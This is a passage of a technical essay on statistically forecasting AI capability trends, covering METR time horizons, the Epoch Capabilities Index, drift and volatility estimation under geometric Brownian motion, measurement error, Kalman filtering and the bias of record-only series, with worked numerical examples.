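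Neither case is strong evidence that scores follow a logit line. Both curves fit any two points perfectly, so each case offers only one real test, and both tests use a result from the same AI model. Both benchmarks also attracted attention because scores on them rose so fast, and a fair comparison would include benchmarks on which progress stalled. But the exponential's failure near the ceiling needs no statistical support, because no AI model can score 121% or 178%. This failure shows only that the score could no longer reflect exponential growth in mathematical ability, not that such growth had stopped.

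### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR avoids the ceiling by asking how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. It first estimates how long skilled people take on each task, then runs the model on the tasks and records its successes and failures. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve behind the logit, to the probability of success against the logarithm of the human time:

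P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. For a hypothetical model with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Probability of success |
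|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

The same curve gives the 80% time horizon, which is about 15 minutes here. The ratio between the two horizons depends on β, so a model whose success rate falls more sharply with task length has an 80% horizon closer to its 50% horizon.

A time horizon has no mathematical upper limit, but the longest tasks in the collection limit how long a horizon can be measured. If a model succeeds at nearly all of these tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data and depends on the assumed curve. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

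### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI uses an equation of the same form but estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores instead of timing people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the model as:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that is higher when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

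This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, by using a third model that was tested on both benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 50% on the easier benchmark, so its capability is 0, and model Y scores 88%, so its capability is 2. Y scores 27% on the harder benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model Z scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 4, compared with 0 for X.

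In reality the slopes are unknown and no set of values matches every score exactly, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the total squared error. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, uses each model's best score on each benchmark, and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

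With a single benchmark, the method reduces to taking the logit of the score. The ECI is therefore a many-benchmark version of the logit, and it has the same obstacle to percentage growth, which is that its zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Percentage increases in the ECI depend on the choice of scale, so they don't measure progress in AI. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, an increase of 66%. On the scale of Epoch AI's public index, the two models score about 126 and 150, an increase of 19%.

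### Turning the index into an exponential

Differences on the ECI have a clearer use than ratios, and exponentiation turns constant differences into constant ratios. If capability C rises by g units a year, then e^(kC) grows exponentially at the continuous rate kg for any positive k. The growth rate therefore depends on k, which the benchmark scores cannot determine. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, k = 1 gives growth of 73% a year, while k = 3.69 gives about 660%.

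The value of 3.69 comes from METR's time horizons. The paper's authors fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data and keeping the rest to check the result. The line explained 85% of the variation in the log horizons. Written in terms of the horizon itself, in minutes, it is:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, which is 48 times as long. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 a year, so it doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of about five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.

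The logit of a single benchmark can be used in a similar way, though less reliably. For GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, a linear fit on the logit explained 75% of the variation in the log horizon. For FrontierMath it explained 97%, but only about ten models had both measures, and so few points can produce a close fit by chance. The median across 18 benchmarks was 62%.

The value of k does not affect a forecast of when a given capability will arrive. Doubling k doubles the log drift, the volatility and the log distance to the threshold, so the probability of reaching that capability by a given date stays the same. A GBM for e^(kC) and a Brownian motion with drift for C are the same forecast in different units. The choice of k does change the growth rate, so the same trend can be reported as growth of 73% or 660% a year.

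The ECI is also not fully independent of the METR results it agrees with, because Epoch AI's current index includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks.

### Whether any scale has a natural unit

The freedom to choose k is part of a wider objection that benchmark scales have no natural unit. A percentage score counts tasks that a designer selected, so a rise from 10% to 20% need not be the same gain in capability as a rise from 70% to 80%. The ECI has its own unit, but that unit comes from the logistic equation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double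 its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

Model rankings are more robust than the gaps between models' scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that correcting the problems raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. GPT-5 Pro's Tier 4 score rose from 13% to 19.5%. Stable rankings help in judging which model is better, but they don't help a GBM forecast, which relies on the size of each change.

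Time horizons are one answer to the objection, because people already measure work in hours. Twice as much human time has a clear meaning to an employer who pays by the hour. In principle, time horizons also depend less on the mix of tasks. Adding a hundred very hard tasks to a benchmark lowers every model's percentage score, but it should hardly change the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

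The growth rate also doesn't depend much on how fast the human workers are, provided that their speeds differ by the same factor on every task. If METR had timed people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would be twice as long and the growth rate would be the same. If slower people fell further behind on longer tasks, the rate would change. For example, if their times were proportional to the original times raised to the power 1.2, growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of 7 months would become 5.8 months.

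Critics of the time horizon reply that the exponential growth may come from the task collection and the logistic fit. METR's horizons track the plain percentage of tasks solved very closely, and the horizon doubles with roughly every 6 additional percentage points. To see why, suppose a simplified collection has ten tasks for every doubling of length between 1 minute and 17 hours, and that models solve every task up to some length and none beyond. A model that solves 50 of the 100 tasks has a horizon of 32 minutes, and one that solves 60 has a horizon of 64 minutes. If the number of solved tasks rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

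The critics are right that the time horizon adds little information to the percentage score on METR's tasks, but that doesn't mean the method creates exponential growth. The horizon doubles in the simplified collection because the ten additional tasks take people up to twice as long. If the tasks were spread evenly over minutes rather than over doublings, the percentage score would show a different trend, but the horizons would be much the same. As Nguyen and Fithian noted, the method does not use release dates, and researchers can replace the logistic curve with quite different ones and still find an exponential trend. The relation between length and success also holds without the shortest tasks, although the fit is looser. Average success then falls by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length, compared with 7.2 points when those tasks are included.

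The criticism applies more strongly to the individual estimates. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed all of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and although there were only about six, these failures lowered the whole fitted curve. Better results can also lower the estimate. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

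Task selection also remains a problem. METR's original collection had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for much of 2025. METR had also published short descriptions of many of its tasks, so a developer could have trained a model on similar ones. Most of the collection consists of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria, so time horizons are measured in hours of that kind of work. The horizons also contain measurement error.

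Even when a time horizon is measured well, minutes are a natural unit only for task length. METR's estimates rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each extra minute added equally to general capability, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier AI research combined. On a log scale, it is a little more than one doubling. A GBM forecast of time horizons can therefore be a reasonable forecast of the length of software tasks that AI models complete. Treating its growth rate as the growth rate of intelligence or economic value requires a separate argument about how those quantities depend on task length.

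## Estimating drift and volatility from a few points

A GBM forecast of time horizons needs estimates of the log drift ν and the volatility σ. The drift is easy to calculate from METR's data, but if GBM is the right model, the estimate becomes more accurate only as the data span a longer period, no matter how many AI models METR tests.

### The two estimators

AI companies release models at irregular intervals, so the formulas have to allow for steps of different lengths. Let y be the natural logarithm of the score, Δyᵢ its change between one release and the next, and Δtᵢ the length of that step in years. The n steps together make up the observation span T. The estimated log drift, written ν̂, is the total change divided by the total time:

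ν̂ = (y_last − y_first)/T

Farmer and Lafond use the same estimator for yearly data, where it equals the average of the yearly changes. Adding up the changes cancels every value except the first and the last, so two points are enough to estimate the drift. This also works for uneven dates if each step's annual growth rate is weighted by the step's length. Taking an unweighted average of the rates is a mistake, because a jump over a few weeks then counts as much as two years of slower growth.

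The volatility estimate does use the points in between. Over a step of length Δt, the random part of the change has a variance of σ²Δt, so long steps naturally produce larger deviations. Dividing each squared deviation by the length of its step makes them comparable:

σ̂² = 1/(n − 1) × Σ (Δyᵢ − ν̂Δtᵢ)²/Δtᵢ

The divisor is n − 1 because ν̂ comes from the same data, which makes the deviations slightly too small. Farmer and Lafond also divide by n − 1, since they often work with only five yearly changes. With four steps, dividing by n would lower the estimated volatility by 13%.

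### Why more frequent releases do not improve the drift estimate

Under GBM, the logarithm changes by νT + σW(T) over the whole span. Dividing by T gives the estimate:

ν̂ = ν + σW(T)/T

W(T) has variance T, so the error has variance σ²T/T², or σ²/T. The standard error of the drift is therefore σ/√T, which doesn't depend on the number of releases. An extra release in the middle of the period adds detail about the path but doesn't change the endpoints, which determine the drift estimate.

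In 1980 the economist Robert Merton pointed out that the precision of an estimate of expected stock returns depends on how many years the prices cover, not how often they are recorded. For a share index with a volatility of 0.2, estimating the log drift with a standard error of 0.01, or one percentage point a year, takes 400 years of prices, even if they are recorded every minute. The relative standard error of volatility, roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), does fall as the number of steps grows. A year of daily prices gives the index's volatility to within about 5%, but the standard error of its drift is still 0.2, several times any plausible drift.

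AI progress has a much higher drift than a share index, so a few years of data can show that the drift is positive. But halving the standard error of the drift still requires observing for four times as long. METR's 2025 paper suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls that estimate speculative because it rested on only six data points. Under GBM, the bigger problem was that those points covered little more than a year, since sixty models from the same period would have given the same standard error.

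### What the two noise models claim about AI progress

Log-linear regression makes a different assumption about the noise:

yᵢ = a + btᵢ + eᵢ

Here b is the slope, which corresponds to the log drift, and each eᵢ is an independent deviation with standard deviation s. The standard error of the slope is s/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where t̄ is the average date. For N evenly spaced releases over a span T, this is approximately 3.5s/(T√N). Unlike under GBM, more releases within the same span reduce the standard error. Doubling the span at the same release rate reduces it by a factor of about 2.8, compared with 1.4 under GBM.

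The regression's extra precision comes from assuming a fixed path. That assumption is reasonable if something steady, such as growth in computing power, sets the general level of capability, and individual models land above or below it because of release timing or how well they suit METR's tasks. GBM, in which deviations persist, is the better description if companies build each model on the last one, so that discoveries and mistakes carry over to later models.

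Both kinds of noise are probably present. A statistical test could show which kind dominates, but Farmer and Lafond found most of their series too short for such tests, even though the series often had 15 or 20 points. They instead compared the statistical models by their forecasts, pooling results across many technologies. A forecaster with data on only a handful of AI models has to choose between them partly by judgement.

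### Five models from METR's data

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, provides enough data for a small worked example. The table lists five of its estimates and the steps between them. Each deviation is the actual change in the logarithm minus the change expected at the estimated drift.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Step (years) | Change in logarithm | Expected change | Squared deviation ÷ step |
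|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 1.952 | 2.842 | 3.265 | 0.092 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 0.140 | 0.701 | 0.234 | 1.568 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 0.309 | 0.570 | 0.518 | 0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 0.298 | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | 2.700 | 4.516 | 4.516 | 1.700 |

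The log drift is 4.516/2.700, or 1.67 a year, which gives a doubling time of 151 days. Averaging the annual rates of the four steps would give 2.42 and a doubling time of 105 days, mainly because of the jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 in 51 days. The estimated variance is 1.700/3, or 0.567, so the volatility is 0.75. The mean growth rate μ is 1.96.

The standard error of the drift is 0.75/√2.70, or 0.46. Because four steps give only a rough estimate of σ, the 95% interval uses Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. It extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 if σ were known. This gives a range of 0.21 to 3.13 for the log drift, which corresponds to doubling times between 3.2 years and 81 days. If the true drift is at the low end, time horizons grow by 24% a year, and the 91-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was mostly chance.

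The volatility is just as uncertain. If GBM is correct, the total in the last column, 1.700, divided by the true σ² follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.216 to 9.35. Dividing 1.700 by these values and taking square roots gives a 95% confidence interval for σ of 0.43 to 2.8.

Regression on the same five points gives a slope of 1.68 and the same doubling time of 151 days. The models deviate from the line by about 0.24 on the log scale, or roughly 27%. The standard error of the slope is 0.11, a quarter of the GBM figure, and the 95% interval for the doubling time is 124 to 193 days. Both methods use the same data and give the same central estimate, so their intervals differ in width only because they make different assumptions about noise.

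Most of that difference comes from one measurement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is below the trend. o3 is back above it 51 days later. In the regression, this is one modest deviation. Under GBM, it is a bad shock followed immediately by a good one, and the second shock supplies 92% of the total in the last column. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the drift estimate is the same, but the volatility falls from 0.75 to 0.14 and the interval for the doubling time shrinks to 124 to 195 days, almost the same as the regression's. We would expect a quick return to trend if the deviation were temporary noise, including errors in METR's measurements.

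The drift estimate depends entirely on the first and last points. METR's 95% interval for GPT-4's time horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. If the true value were 6.9 minutes, the doubling time would be 178 days rather than 151. The regression slope also depends mostly on GPT-4's point, because GPT-4 was released so long before the other models that it accounts for 74% of the squared spread in dates.

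These five rows are only an illustration, and METR's own fit uses more models. The rows also predate March 2026, when METR corrected a curve-fitting error that had inflated recent time horizons. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours after the correction, down from 5.3. Changing only that value makes the doubling time 154 days.

### The longer frontier series

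Wikipedia's *METR* lists time horizons for more models on the same collection of tasks. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this adds six records to the series: GPT-4o at 6 minutes, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11 and 20, o1-preview at 19, o1 at 38 and Gemini 3 Pro at 237. The list rounds to the minute, and the calculation leaves out two early models that tie with GPT-4 at 4 minutes. With eleven records instead of five models, the estimates are:

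| Estimate | Five models | Eleven records |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under regression (95% interval) | 151 days (124 to 193 days) | 134 days (108 to 178 days) |
| Doubling time under GBM (95% interval) | 151 days (81 days to 3.2 years) | 151 days (78 days to about 8 years) |
| Volatility under GBM (95% interval) | 0.75 (0.43 to 2.8) | 1.16 (0.79 to 2.1) |

The GBM doubling time is unchanged because the first and last points are the same. The interval for the volatility is narrower, as it should be with more steps, but the volatility estimate is higher, which widens the interval for the doubling time. The upper end of that interval, about eight years, is approximate because small changes in the rounded figures can shift it by several years.

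Gemini 3 Pro is the main reason for the higher volatility. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days later with a time horizon 35% longer. Under GBM, a 35% rise over so short a step is a very large shock, and it contributes 38% of the sum of scaled squared deviations. Leaving out Gemini 3 Pro reduces the estimated volatility from 1.16 to 0.94. AI capability probably didn't jump that much in under a week. Two companies finished different models at about the same time, and METR measured both imprecisely.

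The longer series also raises doubts about the regression. GPT-4 is far above the fitted line, and the next five records, from GPT-4o to o1, are all below it. Independent deviations would rarely produce this pattern. It could come from shocks that persisted or from a trend that was not a straight line. Either way, the regression's interval of 108 to 178 days is probably too narrow. The GBM interval is probably too wide, because it treats every gap between neighbouring models as a permanent change in capability.

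METR's own regression for models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. METR resamples the tasks and the models' attempts at them, so its interval estimates how much the doubling time could have differed with other tasks. It doesn't account for how AI progress itself could have gone differently. It therefore measures something different from the regression interval for the eleven records, although the two look similar.

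One new record at the end can change the GBM estimate more than all six additions in the middle. Wikipedia gives Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, a time horizon of 719 minutes. Ending the series with this model shortens the estimated doubling time from 151 days to 138. The estimate also depends on which models METR tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

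### Adding prior information

A forecaster usually has some idea of the drift or volatility before using the data. A prior expresses this belief as a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. The prior hardly affects the result when the series is long, but with four steps it can affect the result more than the data do.

A prior for volatility could come from other technologies. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster average improvement also had more volatile costs. A straight-line fit to their data gives a volatility of 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in log cost. A fit on logarithmic scales gives about 0.51 times that improvement to the power 0.72. For a technology improving by 0.10 a year, both formulas give about 0.10.

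At METR's rate of 1.67, they give different values, 1.29 and 0.73. Both are extrapolations well beyond the evidence, because the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 a year. Both also rely on the assumption that the time horizons of AI models behave like the costs of transistors and chemicals.

A simple way to include a prior guess σ₀ of the volatility is to treat it as the result of k extra steps. The estimated variance for the five models then becomes (1.700 + kσ₀²)/(3 + k), and the t distribution has 3 + k degrees of freedom. The table uses k = 10. Its last two rows instead fix the volatility at 0.75, and the final row also adds a prior on the drift.

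| Prior | Central doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 151 days | 81 days to 3.2 years |
| Volatility near 0.73 | 151 days | 96 to 361 days |
| Volatility near 1.29 | 151 days | 78 days to 6.3 years |
| Volatility fixed at 0.75 | 151 days | 98 to 327 days |
| Volatility fixed at 0.75, log drift near 1.25 | 171 days | 118 to 310 days |

A prior near 0.73 barely changes the volatility estimate, but it lowers the upper end of the interval from 3.2 years to just under one. It does so by ruling out very high volatilities, which is impossible with four steps alone. However, the result then depends on a formula for other technologies. The alternative formula also fits those technologies well, and using it raises the upper end to 6.3 years.

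The obvious source of a prior for the drift is the period before the data begin. On METR's older collection of tasks, the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023. This is a log drift of 1.25 per year, or a doubling time of about 200 days. Estimates that include 2023–2025 would be a poor choice because they would count the same evidence twice.

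The analyst also has to decide how much weight to give the earlier period. The last row of the table uses a normal prior with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which allows for a substantial change in the growth rate after GPT-4. The combined estimate weights each source by the inverse of its squared standard error. The five models have a standard error of 0.46, so they get 54% of the weight and the prior gets 46%. The combined log drift is 1.48, with a standard error of 0.34.

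This prior lowers the forecast rate of progress, which is a mistake if progress has permanently sped up. Suppose the true log drift is now 2.5, a doubling time of about 100 days. Estimates from the data alone would average 2.5, with large errors in both directions, while the combined estimate would average 1.93, a doubling time of 131 days. The prior reduces the typical squared error if the true drift is between about 0.41 and 2.09 (doubling times from 1.7 years down to 121 days), and increases it otherwise.

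Farmer and Lafond faced a bias-variance trade-off. Their more general model has a parameter for how strongly one year's shock carries over into the next. Estimates of this parameter varied widely between technologies, so they used a single value for all of them, even though they doubted that the true values were identical. The error from ignoring real differences was smaller than the error from estimating each value separately.

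METR's logistic fit normally gives each model its own slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also tried giving every model the same slope, which amounts to an extremely strong prior that slopes don't differ between models. It tested this by leaving out a family of related tasks, refitting the curves and predicting the results on the missing tasks. The shared slope gave better predictions than any of the alternatives, including separate slopes.

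The error that METR corrected in March 2026 also acted as a prior. The fitting procedure included a penalty that pulled each slope towards zero, although there was no good reason to expect slopes near zero. This made the curves too shallow, and removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The penalty distorted the results of the most capable models, which matter most for the end of the series. A prior centred on the average slope would have improved the predictions.

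A result can also look like a finding when it mostly reflects the prior. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the time horizons, includes a model in which growth becomes infinite at some future date. After fitting, the distribution for that date was almost the same as the prior, so it mainly reflected the analyst's starting assumption rather than METR's data. Comparing a parameter's distribution before and after the fit exposes this problem, and with four steps the comparison is worth making for the volatility as well as the drift.

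## Measurement error, record-only series and uneven release dates

The formulas for drift and volatility assume that each score is an AI model's exact capability on its release date and that the series includes falls as well as rises. In practice, scores contain measurement error, a frontier series leaves out every fall, and companies choose when to release their models. Some of these problems raise the estimates and others lower them.

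### Measurement error as false volatility

Suppose each measured log score equals the true log score plus an independent error with standard deviation s. The change between two scores then contains two errors, with a combined variance of 2s². Because the volatility estimator divides each squared deviation by the time between the scores, Δt, the errors add about 2s²/Δt to the estimated variance. This term grows without limit as releases get closer together, whereas real volatility contributes σ² at any spacing.

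METR's 95% intervals give a rough estimate of s. Each interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so s is its width on the log scale divided by 3.92. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which gives 0.31, and o3's runs from 74 to 201 minutes, which gives 0.25. GPT-4's interval gives 0.37. The table uses a round 0.3 and assumes that true capability grows with no volatility.

| Time between releases | Volatility that the estimator finds |
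|---|---|
| 6 days | 3.3 |
| 51 days | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 0.60 |
| 1 year | 0.42 |
| 2 years | 0.30 |

Even if σ were zero, errors of this size would produce an average variance estimate of 0.83 for the release dates of the five models in the earlier example. The actual estimate was 0.57, which corresponds to a volatility of 0.75, so measurement error could account for all of the estimated volatility.

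Most of that estimate came from the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, when the log horizon rose by 0.47 more than expected from the drift. If the two measurement errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the excess is 1.2 standard deviations. Measurement error alone would produce a deviation at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

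Measurement error does not bias the drift estimate if it is equally likely to raise or lower a score. It adds √2 × s/T to the uncertainty, or 0.16 a year over the 2.7 years of the example. This part shrinks as 1/T, faster than the part from real volatility. The false volatility from measurement error is a larger problem because it makes both the interval for the drift and the forecast range too wide.

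Measurement errors, unlike real shocks, also tend to make neighbouring changes deviate in opposite directions, because a score that is too low makes the change before it too small and the change after it too large. The changes around Claude 3.7 Sonnet show this pattern, but a single reversal is weak evidence of error.

### Errors that models share

The calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 assumed independent errors, but METR gives all models largely the same tasks. If the tasks lasting one to two hours suit AI models unusually well, both horizons are overestimated, but the difference between them hardly changes. METR therefore says error bars for comparisons between models are a bit smaller than those for single models.

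If the errors of the two models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 0.40 to 0.28, and the surprise becomes 1.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, it becomes 2.5, which would be hard to attribute to measurement error. The correlation is probably higher for models with similar horizons, because the same tasks determine both results. The errors of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less correlated, since GPT-4's horizon depends largely on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours.

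One cannot calculate the correlation from the published intervals, because METR resamples separately for each model. To measure the shared error, one would draw a single sample of tasks, refit every model on it, record the differences between models, and repeat. More attempts per task would help little, because METR typically makes eight already and considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

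The human completion times used to set task lengths are another source of shared error. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks without usable timings, and 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the results, which widened the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide all the horizons by 2.3, but a factor common to all horizons leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling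 time.

Errors also matter more in some parts of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small gain in ability, or a small error in the measured success rate, can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Several of the 2024 records lie in this range.

### A hidden capability and a noisy score

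A state-space model keeps measurement error and volatility apart by describing them in separate equations. Let x be the logarithm of the true capability, which nobody observes, and y the logarithm of the score:

xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + νΔtᵢ + σ√Δtᵢ × ηᵢ

yᵢ = xᵢ + sεᵢ

Here ηᵢ and εᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The first equation is the geometric random walk, in which shocks persist. The second adds to each score an error that doesn't affect the others. The model reduces to GBM observed at the release dates if s is zero, and to log-linear regression if σ is zero. The two noise models of the previous section are therefore its extreme cases.

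The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, estimates the hidden capability one release at a time. It keeps a running estimate m of x and a variance P that measures how uncertain the estimate is. At each new release, it goes through four steps:

1. Forecast the capability by adding the expected growth, νΔt, to m, and raise the variance to P + σ²Δt.
2. Subtract the forecast from the new log score to get the surprise.
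3. Divide the forecast variance by the sum of the forecast variance and s². The result is the weight that the surprise deserves, called the gain.
4. Add the gain times the surprise to the forecast, and multiply the variance by one minus the gain.

The gain is close to 1 when capability has had a long time to change since the last release or when the new measurement is precise, and close to 0 when releases are close together or the measurement is imprecise.

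The table shows the results of applying the filter to the five models, with a log drift of 1.67, a volatility of 0.5 and a measurement error of 0.3. The filter starts from GPT-4's measured horizon of 3.5 minutes. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Forecast | Measured | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 | 60 | 87% | 63 |
| o3 | 80 | 121 | 56% | 101 |
| GPT-5 | 169 | 214 | 59% | 194 |
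| Claude Opus 4.5 | 319 | 320 | 59% | 320 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out almost two years after GPT-4, so the filter moves its estimate most of the way to Claude's low score. For o3, which came out only 51 days later, the filter attributes nearly half of the difference between the actual and predicted scores to measurement error.

The filter uses only earlier scores. Smoothing adds a second pass backwards through the series, so that later scores can correct earlier estimates. This raises the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 77 minutes and gives 106 minutes for o3. The measured horizon doubled between the two releases, but the smoothed horizon rose by only 38%, much closer to the 26% that drift alone would produce.

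### Why five scores cannot settle the split

In the worked example, the volatility and the measurement error were assumptions. To estimate them, one runs the filter with many pairs of values and compares how well each pair predicts the scores. Writing v for a surprise and F for its predicted variance, which is the forecast variance plus s², the log likelihood is, apart from a constant:

ln L = −½ Σ (ln F + v²/F)

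Large surprises lower the likelihood, and so does predicting a larger variance than necessary. The next table shows the likelihood for five values of σ, as a fraction of the highest, with s fixed at 0.3. Each likelihood is averaged over all possible drifts. The intervals are calculated as if both s and σ were known.

| Volatility | Relative likelihood | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
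| 0 | 1.00 | 130 to 181 days |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 121 to 199 days |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 108 to 247 days |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 96 to 341 days |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 87 days to 1.5 years |

The central doubling time is about 150 days in every row. The best-fitting volatility is zero, but a volatility of 1.0 is still more than a third as likely, so the data hardly distinguish between a smooth trend and a very erratic one. The best-fitting volatility also depends on the assumed measurement error. It rises to about 0.45 if the models share much of their error and the independent part is only 0.15.

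METR's intervals are a useful starting point for s, but they omit temporary deviations from the general level of capability. A model may do unusually well on software tasks because its developer concentrated on them, and the next company's model may not share the advantage. Such a deviation belongs in s even if METR measures the model's performance perfectly.

Capability has little time to change in a few days, so score differences between models released almost together mostly reflect s. Changes over a year or more are more informative about σ. A series with many short and many long gaps between releases would allow a much better estimate than these five scores, which include only one long gap.

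### What happens when only records count

A frontier series never falls, so it corresponds to the running maximum of a GBM path rather than the path itself. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts this kind of maximum for METR's estimates of 26 models.

Suppose that a company releases a model every three months, and that the six models score 100, 90, 130, 120, 160 and 140. The records are 100, 130 and 160. Applying the estimators from the previous section to both series gives very different results:

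| Series | Log drift | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| All six releases | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| The three records | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Keeping only record scores removes the falls and the recoveries that follow them, so the record series looks almost free of risk. It also raises the estimated drift, because the series ends on a high score. Part of this increase comes from ending the measurement period at the last record. Three more months passed without a new record, and counting them lowers the drift of the record series from 0.47 to 0.38. Forecasters who fit a line through the records alone also ignore the time since the last record.

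The upward bias in the estimated drift is largest when true growth is slow. If capability had no drift and a volatility of 0.75, its maximum over 2.7 years of continuous testing would still rise by an average of σ√(2T/π), or 0.98, on the log scale. An analyst would then estimate a doubling time of 1.9 years for a quantity that was not growing on average. With strong growth, the path rarely stays far below its maximum. The average gap is at most σ²/(2ν), which is 0.17 for the estimates from the five models. Over 2.7 years, this adds no more than 0.06 to a yearly drift of 1.67. Recording only new highs therefore has little effect on the estimated drift for METR's series, though it can still hide volatility.

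Measurement error makes the selection problem worse. When several models have about the same capability, the one with the luckiest measurement sets the record. If METR tested five equally capable models with independent errors of 0.3, the highest estimate would be about 40% too high on average. This bias would cancel out of the drift if it were constant, but if the number of competing models grew from one to five over 2.7 years, the growing bias would add 0.13 a year to the drift. A record set by a lucky measurement also keeps out of the series a slightly better model whose measurement is less lucky.

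A forecaster can reduce these biases by including each company's leading model whether or not it set a record. Small, cheap models should still be excluded, since their lower scores do not mean that capability fell. If only records are available, the forecaster can simulate how they were selected. For each choice of drift, volatility and measurement error, the forecaster generates many paths with realistic release dates and keeps only the records, then looks for the parameters whose simulated records resemble the real ones. Applying a Kalman filter directly to the records is less suitable, because the measurement errors in record scores do not average zero.

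### Delayed, clustered and unreleased models

A model's release date is when the public got access to it, which can be months after its developer finished training it. If every model had the same delay, the whole trend would shift later and the drift would be unaffected. The shift would still matter for estimating how capable companies' internal models are. At a log drift of 1.67 per year, three months of progress makes the time horizon about 50% longer.

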